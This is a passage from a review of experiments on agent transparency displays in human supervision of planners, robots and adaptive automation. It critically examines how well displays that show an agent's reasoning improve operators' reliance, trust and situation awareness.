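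sensitivity (*d′*) = z(*p*) − z(*m*)

bias = −½ × [z(*p*) + z(*m*)]

Sensitivity is zero for someone who cannot tell right plans from wrong ones, and negative bias means a lean towards accepting.

In the 2024 experiment, participants who saw no statement of confidence accepted 85% of right plans and 28% of wrong ones with the plain display, and 91% and 27% with the full display. These percentages correspond to a rise in sensitivity from 1.62 to 1.95 and a shift in bias from −0.23 to −0.36. The paper instead averages each participant's scores, and reports a rise from 1.79 to 2.18 and a shift from −0.23 to −0.40. With the full display, participants were better at telling right plans from wrong ones and also more inclined to accept plans in general.

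If sensitivity had risen by the same amount and bias had not changed, the formulas would give about 89% proper use and 77% correct rejection. The actual figures were 91% and 73%. Nearly all of the improvement was in accepting correct plans, and the rate at which people rejected wrong ones hardly changed.

This was not necessarily a mistake. When three plans in four are right, the bias that produces the most correct decisions is about −0.56, so participants with the full display were still slightly too sceptical by that measure. But if accepting a bad plan does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, they were accepting plans too readily. The ratio would be higher in most military uses, though the experimenters did not try to estimate it.

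Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their team's experiments that compared a plain display with a full one. The full display increased proper use, sensitivity, and ratings of trust and usability, while reducing decision times and perceived workload. It did not change correct rejection, and it increased the bias towards agreeing with the advice.

These results are consistent, but they come from one team's version of one task. The team's two newest experiments also gave weaker results than the four before them. In Experiment 1, sensitivity did not differ between displays, while bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, so participants seem to have agreed with the advice more often without judging it better. In Experiment 2, the overall test for sensitivity narrowly missed significance, although the confidence interval for the direct comparison of the plain and full displays excluded zero.

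All four earlier experiments in the pool showed a rise in sensitivity, so the pool leaves out the least favourable result from this line of work. *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021) compared displays in a related task. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, the extra information made operators more biased towards agreeing, reduced their correct rejections and lowered their sensitivity, which it was meant to improve. The pooled estimate is therefore an average over this team's later displays, and other displays built on the same three levels have made performance worse.

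Practice seems to matter too. In Experiment 2 of the 2025 paper, people who saw the full display in their first block of 50 missions did no better than people who started with the plain one. In the third and last block, people who saw the full display had higher sensitivity than people who saw the plain one, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The groups had roughly 30 people each, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but people plausibly need time to learn where to look on a crowded graph. Experiments with a short session may understate how much a full display could help someone who uses it every day.

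### When the agent becomes more or less reliable

Gegoff and colleagues varied the agent's reliability in their 2023 experiment with four groups of about 48 people. Each group completed 120 missions with either the 1+2 or the 1+2+3 display and an agent that was either 65% or 90% reliable. These percentages count only missions in which both the agent's information and its plan were right, so the advice itself was right somewhat more often. Instead of giving participants the figures, the experimenters described one agent as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as highly reliable but not perfect.

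With the 1+2 display, proper use was about one standard deviation lower for the less reliable agent. With the full display, it did not differ reliably between the two agents. The researchers conclude that showing the agent's working prevents disuse of an unreliable agent, because people can judge each plan on its merits instead of on the agent's record.

Some of the apparent disuse could be a failure to spot harmless errors. Under the strict definition of proper use, a participant who accepted the right plan but misjudged the accuracy of the information did not score a hit, and an unreliable agent makes more of the small errors that people can misjudge. Gegoff and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 90 missions that were the same for both agents and found the same effects or stronger ones. The mix of missions therefore doesn't explain the result, but it is still unclear how often people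 turned down good plans.

The full display did not help people reject wrong plans from the more reliable agent. They rejected 65% of that agent's wrong plans with the full display and 67% with the 1+2 display, so they accepted about one in three with either. People using the full display rejected 76% of the less reliable agent's wrong plans.

The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is modest. The overall analysis found no significant interaction between display and reliability, and the reported p-value of 0.02 for the drop corresponds to a one-sided test. Each person also saw at most 12 wrong plans from the more reliable agent. Still, a drop would be expected if people check less when checking seldom finds anything. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft later described the 2023 experiment as showing that the full display improved correct rejection when reliability was low, but the original analysis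 includes no test of that comparison.

Participants trusted the more reliable agent more, rating it 3.14 on a five-point scale against 2.30 for the less reliable one, and trust did not differ between the two displays. This fits the SAT model's original prediction that trust should match what an agent deserves. However, this match did not lead to good judgement of individual plans, since the group that trusted its agent more also let more bad plans through when using the full display.

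The benefit of a fuller display therefore persists when reliability falls, and is probably larger then. The problem arises when reliability is high, which is the condition closest to real use.

### When there is less time

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. In the 2024 experiment with confidence statements, which allowed up to 25 seconds, correct decisions took 11 to 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would cut short many of the harder missions.

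The shorter window made people less accurate and raised their perceived workload. The fuller display made them more accurate, and they trusted the agent more and found it more usable. But the fuller display did not reduce the harm from time pressure, so the two effects seem to add together.

The benefit of transparency seems to persist at 12 seconds in a task with two options and at most three relevant symbols. It has the same limitation as elsewhere. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that the gain came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and that bias towards agreeing with the agent increased. That increase is particularly unwelcome under time pressure, when operators have most reason to rely on the agent.

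A second task has a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants other work to do alongside the vehicle missions. The fuller display raised sensitivity, again mostly through proper use, without changing decision time or workload, but it did not offset the accuracy that people lost to the extra work. These two experiments partly answer the question that Bhaskara raised in 2017, since the benefit seems to persist under both time pressure and a second task.

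### When a mistake costs more

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied risk by making a wrong choice cost participants more money on some missions than on others. Participants could check the agent's advice with a calculator, but they paid for each use. Separate groups received one of two levels of transparency.

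When more was at stake, people used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. This shows that students in a laboratory will check an agent if they have a reason to.

The fuller display did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people used the calculator less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk missions. Loft and colleagues count both as benefits, since people reached equally good decisions with less effort. However, a calculator gives an independent check, while the display shows the agent's own working. An operator who relies on the display instead is no longer checking against anything outside the agent, which could matter a lot when the agent has misread its inputs. Equal accuracy in this experiment suggests that the change did little harm overall, but it is weak evidence about the rare cases in which the agent's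 plan is bad.

The effect of risk has varied between experiments. In Experiment 1 of the 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues labelled missions as low or high risk in blue or red and deducted more from participants' bonuses for wrong choices on high-risk missions. Risk made no difference to proper use, correct rejection, sensitivity or decision time. This may be because the task did not include a calculator, since people in the earlier experiment had responded to risk by checking more.

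### Prompting operators to look harder

Decisions became faster but correct rejections did not change, which suggests that many people look at a full display without using it to test the plan. The Australian team tried three ways of getting them to examine the display more closely.

In one, the operator asks for the information. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned that someone who chooses a fuller display will read it. Participants chose it on 39% of missions in Experiment 1 and 43% in Experiment 2, though it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. About one in six participants in Experiment 1 and nearly one in four in Experiment 2 never asked for it. Participants asked more on missions they had rated as hard (average difficulty 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the rest), but not on risky ones. Choosing did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time, and in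 Experiment 1 they found the work more taxing.

Stating the agent's confidence might also direct people's attention to doubtful plans. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told one group on each mission whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants knew that "highly" confident advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat" confident advice 60%.

People used the labels. They accepted 87% of right plans and rejected 74% of wrong ones when the advice was labelled "somewhat confident", compared with 91% and 64% when it was labelled "highly confident". They also took nearly two seconds longer over "somewhat confident" plans, but the extra time did not make them better at telling right plans from wrong ones, as sensitivity was the same for both labels. The labels changed how willing people were to agree, and over all missions the group with labels did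 no better than the group without them. The fuller display did not change this.

This result seems to conflict with Mercado and colleagues' finding that showing the agent's uncertainty increased correct rejections. The reason may be that a statement that fog might affect speed gives the operator one specific thing to check, while "somewhat confident" applies to the whole plan and doesn't indicate where the fault might be. Nobody has compared the two kinds of statement in the same experiment.

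*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested the most direct prompt, a warning that told some participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. The warning did not improve accuracy or add to the gains from the fuller display, which again helped with accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

Part of the explanation may be that some people cannot make much use of the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment with no, medium or high transparency in the same kind of task. Accuracy rose with transparency only among participants who scored higher on attention control, the ability to keep to relevant information and ignore the rest. If that holds up, the average gains in the other experiments conceal the fact that the display does not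 help some people, and urging them to look harder won't help.

### Which level carries the benefit

Most of these experiments compare Level 1 with Level 1+2+3, so they can't separate the effects of Levels 2 and 3. The two by Gegoff and colleagues can to some extent, because they include a Level 1+2 display.

In 2025, Gegoff and colleagues assigned separate groups to see no extra information, the middle display or the fullest one. Every participant did one block of 60 missions with recommendations and one without. When the agent made recommendations, people with either display chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, four or five percentage points more than people who saw only the advice. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 82.5% of the time. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the middle and fullest displays, which suggests that the gain came from Level 2 and that Level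 3 added little.

Speed and effort showed the opposite pattern. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds without extra information, 19.9 with the middle display and 15.7 with the fullest. Workload ratings were 51, 59 and 53, respectively. Adding more information to the middle display therefore reduced both decision time and workload.

The reason is probably the task that came with the displays. Participants who saw extra information also had to report, after each choice, whether it was accurate. When the display showed only the final scores, checking them meant adding up the effects of the symbols, but when it showed the agent's sums, participants only had to compare numbers. People with the fullest display judged accuracy just as well as people with the middle one, so they don't seem to have saved time by skipping the check. In experiments that never asked for this judgement, people could well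 have saved the same time by skipping it.

The 2023 experiment complicates the division of labour, because moving from level 1+2 to level 1+2+3 raised proper use by six points. The experiment's strict scoring may explain the rise, since participants who can see the agent's calculations can better say whether they are right.

The 2025 experiment also tested whether people would use the information better without a recommendation. Without one, they judged the information's accuracy slightly better (94% against 93%) but chose vehicles less accurately (85% against 89%). Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, the interaction between information and recommendation was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the information is useless on its own.

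These results are not evidence about forecasts. The Australian middle display shows the expected travel time after bad weather, which is close to a Level 3 projection, while the layer that the researchers call Level 3 mainly shows how the agent calculated that time, which is Level 2 reasoning. The plainest display also shows how the agent weighted its criteria, which Stowers and colleagues put in Level 2. The experiments support the narrower claim that showing operators the agent's working next to the raw figures it came from makes checking quicker, rather than a claim about the levels themselves.

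## Experiments on supervising a single ground robot

A soldier who walks alongside a robot mostly watches where it is going, why it has stopped and whether it can finish the route. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida used the SAT levels to design displays for this job, and measured what people knew about the robot and how much they trusted it. They learned less about reliance than in experiments where operators chose between two plans and each choice could be scored as right or wrong, because participants in most of the single-robot experiments had no advice to accept or reject.

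### A robotic mule and its icons

The robot was the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. Its software weighs competing aims, such as saving time and saving resources, based on what it detects around it, the results of its earlier actions, its remaining resources and what its human teammates seem to be doing. It chooses an action, such as rerouting around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts the resources the action will use.

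A soldier on patrol has no time to read text boxes like those in the two-plan experiments. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues explain in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that the designers therefore showed the robot's plan, its main motive and its predicted outcome as a few icons in the corner of the screen, which they had tested on users. The screen also showed the robot's estimate of what its squad was doing. If the squad has halted and the display shows it moving, the soldier can see that the estimate is wrong. The soldier could not correct the robot, but the designers left such controls for a later version.

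### The pilot

Boyce and colleagues ran the first experiment with 45 students in three groups of 15. Each student watched a robot icon follow a fixed path across a map in six scenarios and answered questions along the way.

The first group saw four icons that turned from green to yellow or red as the mission went on, showing the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map. A red zone could mean likely shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and a green zone could mean fire support from friendly forces, clear communications or easy ground. The experimenters counted these zones as Level 2 because they show the constraints on the robot. The third group saw all of this plus a forecast of each resource at the end of the route, and the opacity of each zone showed how certain the information was.

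People who saw the zones could usually explain why the robot's resources had fallen. The second group answered this question correctly 86% of the time and the third group 79%, compared with 31% for the first group. The first group's display did not contain the answer, so their correct response was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered the comparison unfair and compared all three groups only on the four questions that everyone could answer. Average scores on those questions were 78%, 78% and 76%. The overall test was significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons between groups was.

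The forecasts and uncertainty markings did not improve answers over the zones alone. None of the eight questions was about the future, so the forecasts had little chance to help. The students also seem to have ignored both the forecasts and the markings. When the experimenters asked which part of the display was useful, 11 people in the second group named the zones. In the third group, 12 named the current-status icons and three named the zones. Nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that people with a lot of information fall back on the simplest part of the screen.

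The trust results were also tentative. On one questionnaire, given before and after the task, trust rose by about three and a half points in the second group and fell slightly in the other two, but no pairwise comparison was significant. Scores on a second questionnaire moved in the same directions, but there the changes did not differ significantly between groups. Workload did not differ reliably either. Boyce and colleagues called the experiment a pilot and suggested that a within-subjects design would have had more power.

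### Four displays and sixty participants

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports the main experiment, which used that design. The 60 participants watched the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each used all four displays, in varying order.

The Level 1 display showed the robot's location, goal, resources, surroundings and view of its squad. The second display (1+2) added an icon for the robot's main motive, such as time or resources. The third (1+2+3) added the robot's prediction, including the resources it expected to use and the time to its destination. The fourth (1+2+3+U) added auras around the icons for things the robot had detected, showing how uncertain it was about them.

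The experimenters asked participants SAGAT-style questions about the robot. With the 1+2+3 display, participants understood the robot's reasons better than with 1+2, and predicted its future state better than with either simpler display. Their knowledge of what it was currently doing did not differ between displays, and adding uncertainty information did not improve situation awareness further.

Understanding of the robot's reasons improved when the display added a forecast, which is odd because the Level 1+2 display already showed the motive. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report no gain from the motive icon alone. Soldiers may need the forecast to understand the motive. An icon for "resources" means little until the soldier also sees that the robot expects to arrive with a nearly flat battery. The first two displays may also have been too similar, because by the researchers' description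 the Level 1 display already included "the current highest influence on its reasoning". Either way, the result does not fit a scheme in which each layer of the display supports its own level of awareness.

Trust was highest with the 1+2+3 display, and significantly higher than with the two plainer displays. It was slightly lower when the display also included uncertainty, but not significantly. Eta squared, the share of the variation in a measure associated with the experimental conditions, was .097 for trust. For situation awareness, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report modest values of .061 and .066, but they attach both to the single comparison of how well people understood the robot's reasons. The .066 probably belongs to how well people predicted the robot's future state, which their next sentence describes.

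Workload ratings and perceived usability did not differ between displays. Selkowitz and colleagues also found greater cognitive processing with the higher-level displays. Participants may have put more thought into the fuller displays without feeling more burdened, much as the students in Stowers's experiment took longer without reporting more work.

The abstract of an earlier paper, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, reports the same pattern across four displays: trust and situation awareness were best once the display included predictions. The paper probably describes the same experiment rather than a replication, because the Army Research Laboratory counted the later experiment on robot errors as the third and last in the project, which leaves room for only one between it and the pilot. The evidence that predictions help people understand this robot therefore seems to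 rest on one experiment with 60 people.

### Knowing more, trusting more and relying better

Boyce and colleagues open their report with a scenario in which a soldier's display flashes. Mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead, and the robot's display shows another path, sheltered by a rock ledge. The soldier follows the robot's advice and signals the squad to take that path. Participants in the experiments made no such decision. They reported what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen to it next, but could not send it another way or refuse to follow it.

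This limits what the results can show about the SAT model's main claim. Higher situation awareness is evidence that the displays gave people information they could use, and neither of the main two-plan experiments had measured that. But a person can know that the robot is heading for cover to save resources without noticing that this is a bad idea. Single experiments like this one provide little evidence on whether people who know more about an agent also perform better.

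The trust result is even harder to interpret. People trusted the same robot more when they saw its predictions, but there were no decisions to compare with their trust scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the increase was an improvement.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, summarised user tests of the squad robot and the IMPACT planner together and concluded that people calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. The IMPACT experiments offer some support for this, since operators rejected more wrong plans and accepted more right ones. The published results for the squad robot show that trust increased, but not that it was better calibrated.

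The lack of a decision to make may also explain why uncertainty information helped Mercado's operators but not these participants. Mercado's operators were choosing between plans, so they could use a warning about fog to reject one. Participants watching the mule learned that it was unsure about an object on the map but couldn't act on that. The aura might well be useful to a soldier who had to decide whether to follow the robot past the object.

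### When the robot makes mistakes

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied both the robot's transparency and its reliability in a two-by-two within-subjects design. Participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course.

The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes how the squad and the robot encountered various events on the course. The soldiers always responded correctly, but an unreliable robot sometimes misjudged the situation and did the wrong thing. Participants could therefore recognise an error by comparing the robot with the soldiers.

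In every trial, the robot conveyed its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. In the more transparent trials, it also conveyed its underlying logic. The experiment therefore tested the effect of giving deeper reasoning to people who already had some information from all three SAT levels. A comparison with a robot that conveyed none of this information might have produced different results.

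Participants' trust depended mainly on whether the robot made mistakes. After seeing an error, they rated its future reliability lower, even if it made no more errors. These ratings recovered slowly, and participants' confidence in them did not recover during the remaining trials. Participants also found the unreliable robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe. Sharing the robot's underlying logic did not prevent these effects and raised trust only in its ability to collect and filter information.

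Neither transparency nor reliability affected how many targets people found, their workload or their situation awareness. Situation awareness may not have changed because both versions already included the robot's predictions, and adding those is what improved it in Selkowitz's experiment.

Under the SAT model as proposed in 2014, trust should fall when a robot makes mistakes. It is unclear whether participants lowered their trust by the right amount, because a lasting drop after a single error could be an overreaction or a fair inference from few observations. Showing the robot's deeper reasoning should help soldiers adjust their trust more precisely. If the reasoning reveals that the robot mistakes one kind of event for another, a soldier can distrust it in those cases and trust it elsewhere. The ratings suggest, however, that participants lowered their opinion of the robot as a whole.

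Later summaries have described the effects of transparency more favorably. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment on errors among evidence that people trust an agent more, and find it more intelligent, the more it communicates about its goals, motives, predictions and uncertainty. However, the experiment's own abstract attributes the differences in trust to reliability, and the laboratory's account limits the effect of transparency to a single aspect of trust.

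### When the robot asks questions

Follow-up experiments gave participants more to do. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) paired people with a simulated robot in a task modelled on a cordon-and-search operation, in which troops seal off an area and search it. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked the participant for it. The display showed information about the robot's own decision-making, and in some conditions it also showed the robot's prediction of the participant's decisions, which is close to what Lyons called robot-of-human transparency.

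Participants found the robots that asked questions more animate, likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. Replying to the robot also reduced the number of correct identifications, though only when the display covered only the robot's reasoning. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had hoped that two-way exchange would keep operators from getting too much information, but here it distracted them from the task.

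Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues then examined how a robot should ask people to check its assessments. Their 32 participants identified people moving through a cordoned area while the robot searched a building. When the robot detected someone, it asked whether its assessment was accurate, and a participant who disagreed could choose an explanation from a list. The robot used a directive style with one group and a gentler, non-directive style with the other, and both groups went through busy and quiet periods. Performance depended more on how busy participants were than on the robot's style, although style made some difference to response time and workload.

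They also describe a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area and could question it about its state. Most answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked it any. Participants thought they could tell how the robot was doing by watching it, and some had wrong ideas about how it worked. This is a problem for any design in which the operator must request explanations. The Australian participants who could call up a fuller display also left it unopened on most missions.

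### Changing the display during the mission

If a fuller display helps in some situations and slows people down in others, the machine could choose what to show from moment to moment. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built and tested such a system in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Participants could accept or reject the robot's advice, so the experiment measured reliance more directly than the squad-member studies did.

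Each participant searched 15 buildings per mission, and on average half of them contained gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching a building took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but a participant in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury if gunmen were present. The robot was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this figure.

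The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. The medium-transparency display added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors registered and the threshold for calling a building dangerous. The high-transparency display added seven thermal images from inside the building. These levels do not match the SAT levels. Participants can judge the images for themselves, so the images work more like the calculator in Loft's experiment than like an account of the robot's reasoning.

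The penalties determine how useful each display can be. If the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so the average time lost by following the advice is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| How the participant chooses | Robot says light | Robot says heavy | Average per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 9.0 s | 7.0 s | 8.0 s |
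| Always wears heavy armour | 7.0 s | 7.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Always chooses correctly | 4.2 s | 5.8 s | 5.0 s |

A participant who always follows the robot does worse than one who ignores it and always wears heavy armour. The robot's advice helps only if the participant can tell when it is wrong, which in practice means looking at the images. Even perfect judgement would save only 2 seconds per building compared with always wearing heavy armour, not counting the time spent looking at the images.

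#### The model and the policy

Akash and colleagues first collected data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom used all three displays. They fitted a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when the underlying state cannot be observed directly. The hidden states were the participant's trust and workload, each either high or low.

The model estimates trust from whether the participant agrees with the robot, and workload from response time. The robot's recommendation, whether its last recommendation was right, and the display it uses can each move a person between high and low trust or workload. In most situations the fullest display was the most likely to move someone from high trust to low, which Akash and colleagues attribute to people seeing that a recommendation was faulty. Fuller displays also tended to move people from low workload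 to high. But when workload was already high, the medium-transparency display was better than the low-transparency one at reducing it, perhaps because too little information left people puzzling over the decision.

After each building, the system updates its estimate of the participant's trust and workload. It then chooses the display with the best expected result, scored as

reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

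Both rewards are seconds lost, expressed as negative numbers, and the designer sets the weight ζ. At ζ = 0.50, a second of thinking counts as much as a second of searching or recovering from injury. At 0.91, a second of searching or recovering counts about ten times as much as a second of thinking, and at 0.95 it counts nineteen times as much.

With ζ at 0.50, the system never shows the thermal images, which fits the small saving in the table. With the two higher weights, it shows them when it estimates that trust is very high. For example, a participant who has quickly agreed with several correct recommendations may be about to follow a wrong one, and the images give them a reason to check it.

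#### What the test found

Two further groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions, used the adaptive system with the three weights and also completed missions in which the display stayed at medium or high transparency. People made the best choices when the display was always high, and responded faster when it was always low or medium. Every adaptive version fell between fixed high and fixed low on both choice quality and speed. The version with a weight of 0.91 led to better but slower choices than the fixed medium display.

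Akash and colleagues conclude that adapting the display can optimise the team's performance. Their results support only the narrower claim that a designer can use the weight to choose a point between speed and accuracy. A system that showed the images on every third building, regardless of the participant, would probably also fall between the two extremes. Evidence that estimating a person's trust is worthwhile would require the adaptive system to outperform such a schedule, but no test condition alternated displays without regard to the participant's state.

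The model also probably does not track trust. In its high-trust state people agree with the robot about 98% of the time, and in its low-trust state they disagree more than 99% of the time, so its "trust" is nearly the same as agreement. A cautious participant who always wears heavy armour would appear to trust the robot whenever it recommends heavy armour and to distrust it whenever it recommends light. Akash and colleagues describe people's readiness to accept heavy armour as over-trust, but under the study's own penalties accepting is the better choice, because participants lose 7 seconds by accepting and 17 on average by refusing.

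Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled trust and workload as independent, which they may not be. They also fitted the model to data from people who kept the same display for a whole mission, whereas the adaptive system sometimes switched displays between buildings. A person who has just learned where to look may have to search the screen again after each switch, and the model does not account for that extra searching.

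## Tests with trained operators, physical robots and real systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online recruits working with robots that existed only on a screen. An army deciding whether to field a transparent display needs to know whether the gains persist when operators have years of training and robots can break down. Several studies come closer to those conditions, but few of them scored whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, so their evidence is mainly about awareness, trust and workload.

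### Army aviators and a panel that explained the automation

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in 2025. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: pressing a button when a warning light came on, answering radio calls to their own callsign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level.

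An automation system could take over any of these jobs. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model of the tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the job whose removal would help most, and when the estimate fell below a lower threshold, the system picked a job to hand back. It scored about 80% on most jobs, roughly the level of a good novice, so handing everything over was not always best.

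With the opaque display, aviators saw only a row of switches showing which jobs were automated. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds and a forecast for the next five seconds. The panel included some information from each SAT level, although Vogl and colleagues did not design it around those levels. It also gave aviators some control over how the system made its decisions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of that control.

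The experimenters also varied how control changed hands. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the system made the handover itself. Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload, harmed multitasking and monitoring, and left aviators less able to understand the situation and predict what would happen next. They recommend opaque displays for operations, with transparency only in training or on request. This reverses the advice in the laboratory's earlier literature review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), which recommended that automation give pilots clear explanations for its actions, particularly during transfers of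 control.

The experiment's averages support only a small part of the new conclusion. The table below combines the voluntary and forced conditions. Higher scores are better in every row except workload.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent panel | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes, better with the panel |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes, better with the panel |
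| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Awareness of what is happening | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| Awareness of what it means | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes, better with the opaque display |
| Awareness of what comes next | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes, better with the panel |
| Trust in the system's performance, out of 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | No |

The mismatch probably comes from the scoring. Before the analysis, Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. Anyone who forgot the reversal would read the opaque display's poor multitasking scores as good ones. They did not reverse the awareness scores, but their statistical model gave prediction a negative weight on a scale where the opaque display scored higher, which means that aviators also predicted worse with that display. The published averages may be wrong and the written conclusion right, but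 they cannot both be right.

The claim about workload is weak. The overall test, which combined ten measures, found a difference between the displays, but only multitasking efficiency and light monitoring differed reliably when tested alone. Aviators gave almost the same workload ratings with both displays, during the task and after it. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened less with the panel, but the difference was not reliable.

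The panel's one drawback was that aviators did worse on questions such as which jobs the system had automated in the previous round. Their scores were 13 points lower when the system took control by itself (57% against 70%), but only three points lower when the aviator decided (82% against 85%). Perhaps reading about the system's reasons left aviators with less attention for what it had just done, and deciding on each handover themselves made up for this.

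The gain in prediction may also be narrower than it looks, because one of the prediction questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. A moving chart of workload could help someone keep track of time without helping them understand the automation better.

Whether the aviator or the system decided to transfer control affected several outcomes more than the display did. Aviators who made the decision scored 84% on the comprehension questions, against 64% when the system decided, and did much better on the radio task. They also looked less at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust, but the system performed its tasks at about 80%, so looking less could equally be complacency. The experiment had no right and wrong recommendations to score, so it cannot distinguish the two.

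The aviators were experienced pilots, but they had learned this task that day. Lyons's caution about novices who use a machine briefly therefore applies to them almost as much as it does to students.

### Professionals using systems they know

Nuclear control-room crews are closer to expert users because they train for years on the type of plant they run. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room.

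In Experiments 1 and 2, the displays showed the work of component automation, which acts on individual parts of the plant. Examples are controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. Crews performed better when they could see this automation at work. In Experiment 3, the automation carried out the plant's operating procedures itself. The experimenters gave it its own displays, as if it were another member of the crew, but crews did not show the same benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle from component automation to agents.

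This result is awkward for the SAT model, which is about agents. With expert crews in a realistic simulator, transparency helped with the simpler kind of automation but not with the kind that most resembles a planner or a robot teammate.

A controller's status display also sits beside the pump or valve the operator is already watching, whereas an agent's dedicated display is one more place to look. Experiment 3 changed the type of automation and the type of display together, so either could explain the difference. A single failure to find a benefit is weak evidence that none exists.

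Students showed the benefit that these crews did not, though in a much simpler task. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 22 undergraduates worked with a vehicle-planning assistant and a ship-positioning system. When the agents displayed their reasoning as well as their output, accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, NASA-TLX scores fell by five to six points, and the students felt less out of touch with what the agents were doing. The students rated how out of touch they felt on a scale that Jamieson and Skraaning had developed for operators who supervise automated procedures.

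The contrast between the two studies is a reason not to assume that a gain among undergraduates will carry over to a control room. The undergraduates were learning how the agents calculated their scores, while a licensed operator already knows the procedure the automation is carrying out. However, the tasks differed too much for the contrast to prove that expertise removes the benefit.

Fuller information can also help people while slowing them down, as it did in Helldin and colleagues' experiment with a target classifier. Ship navigators have more time, though a poor decision can still ground a vessel. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, to test how transparency affected their awareness,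 workload and task performance. Measuring reliance would also require cases in which the system proposes an unsafe course and the navigator has to overrule it.

### Pairs of operators with nine real robots

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* that the Army group's simulated vehicles lacked important physical properties of mobile robots, which creates a "reality gap" between simulated and physical results. They recruited 18 university students to work in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to get nine small robots to push six objects into a goal area. Large objects were worth two points and small ones one, for a maximum of eight.

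The students controlled the robots through a tablet that added graphics to its camera's view of the room. Every pair played four games, each with a different display:

- With no transparency, the students could send commands but received no information back through the interface.
- With central transparency, each robot carried a label showing its task and an arrow showing its heading, and the partner's commands appeared on the robots and objects concerned.
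- With peripheral transparency, panels at the edges of the screen showed which robots and objects were active and which robots had errors, and a text log listed the partner's last three actions.
- With mixed transparency, the students had both sets of information.

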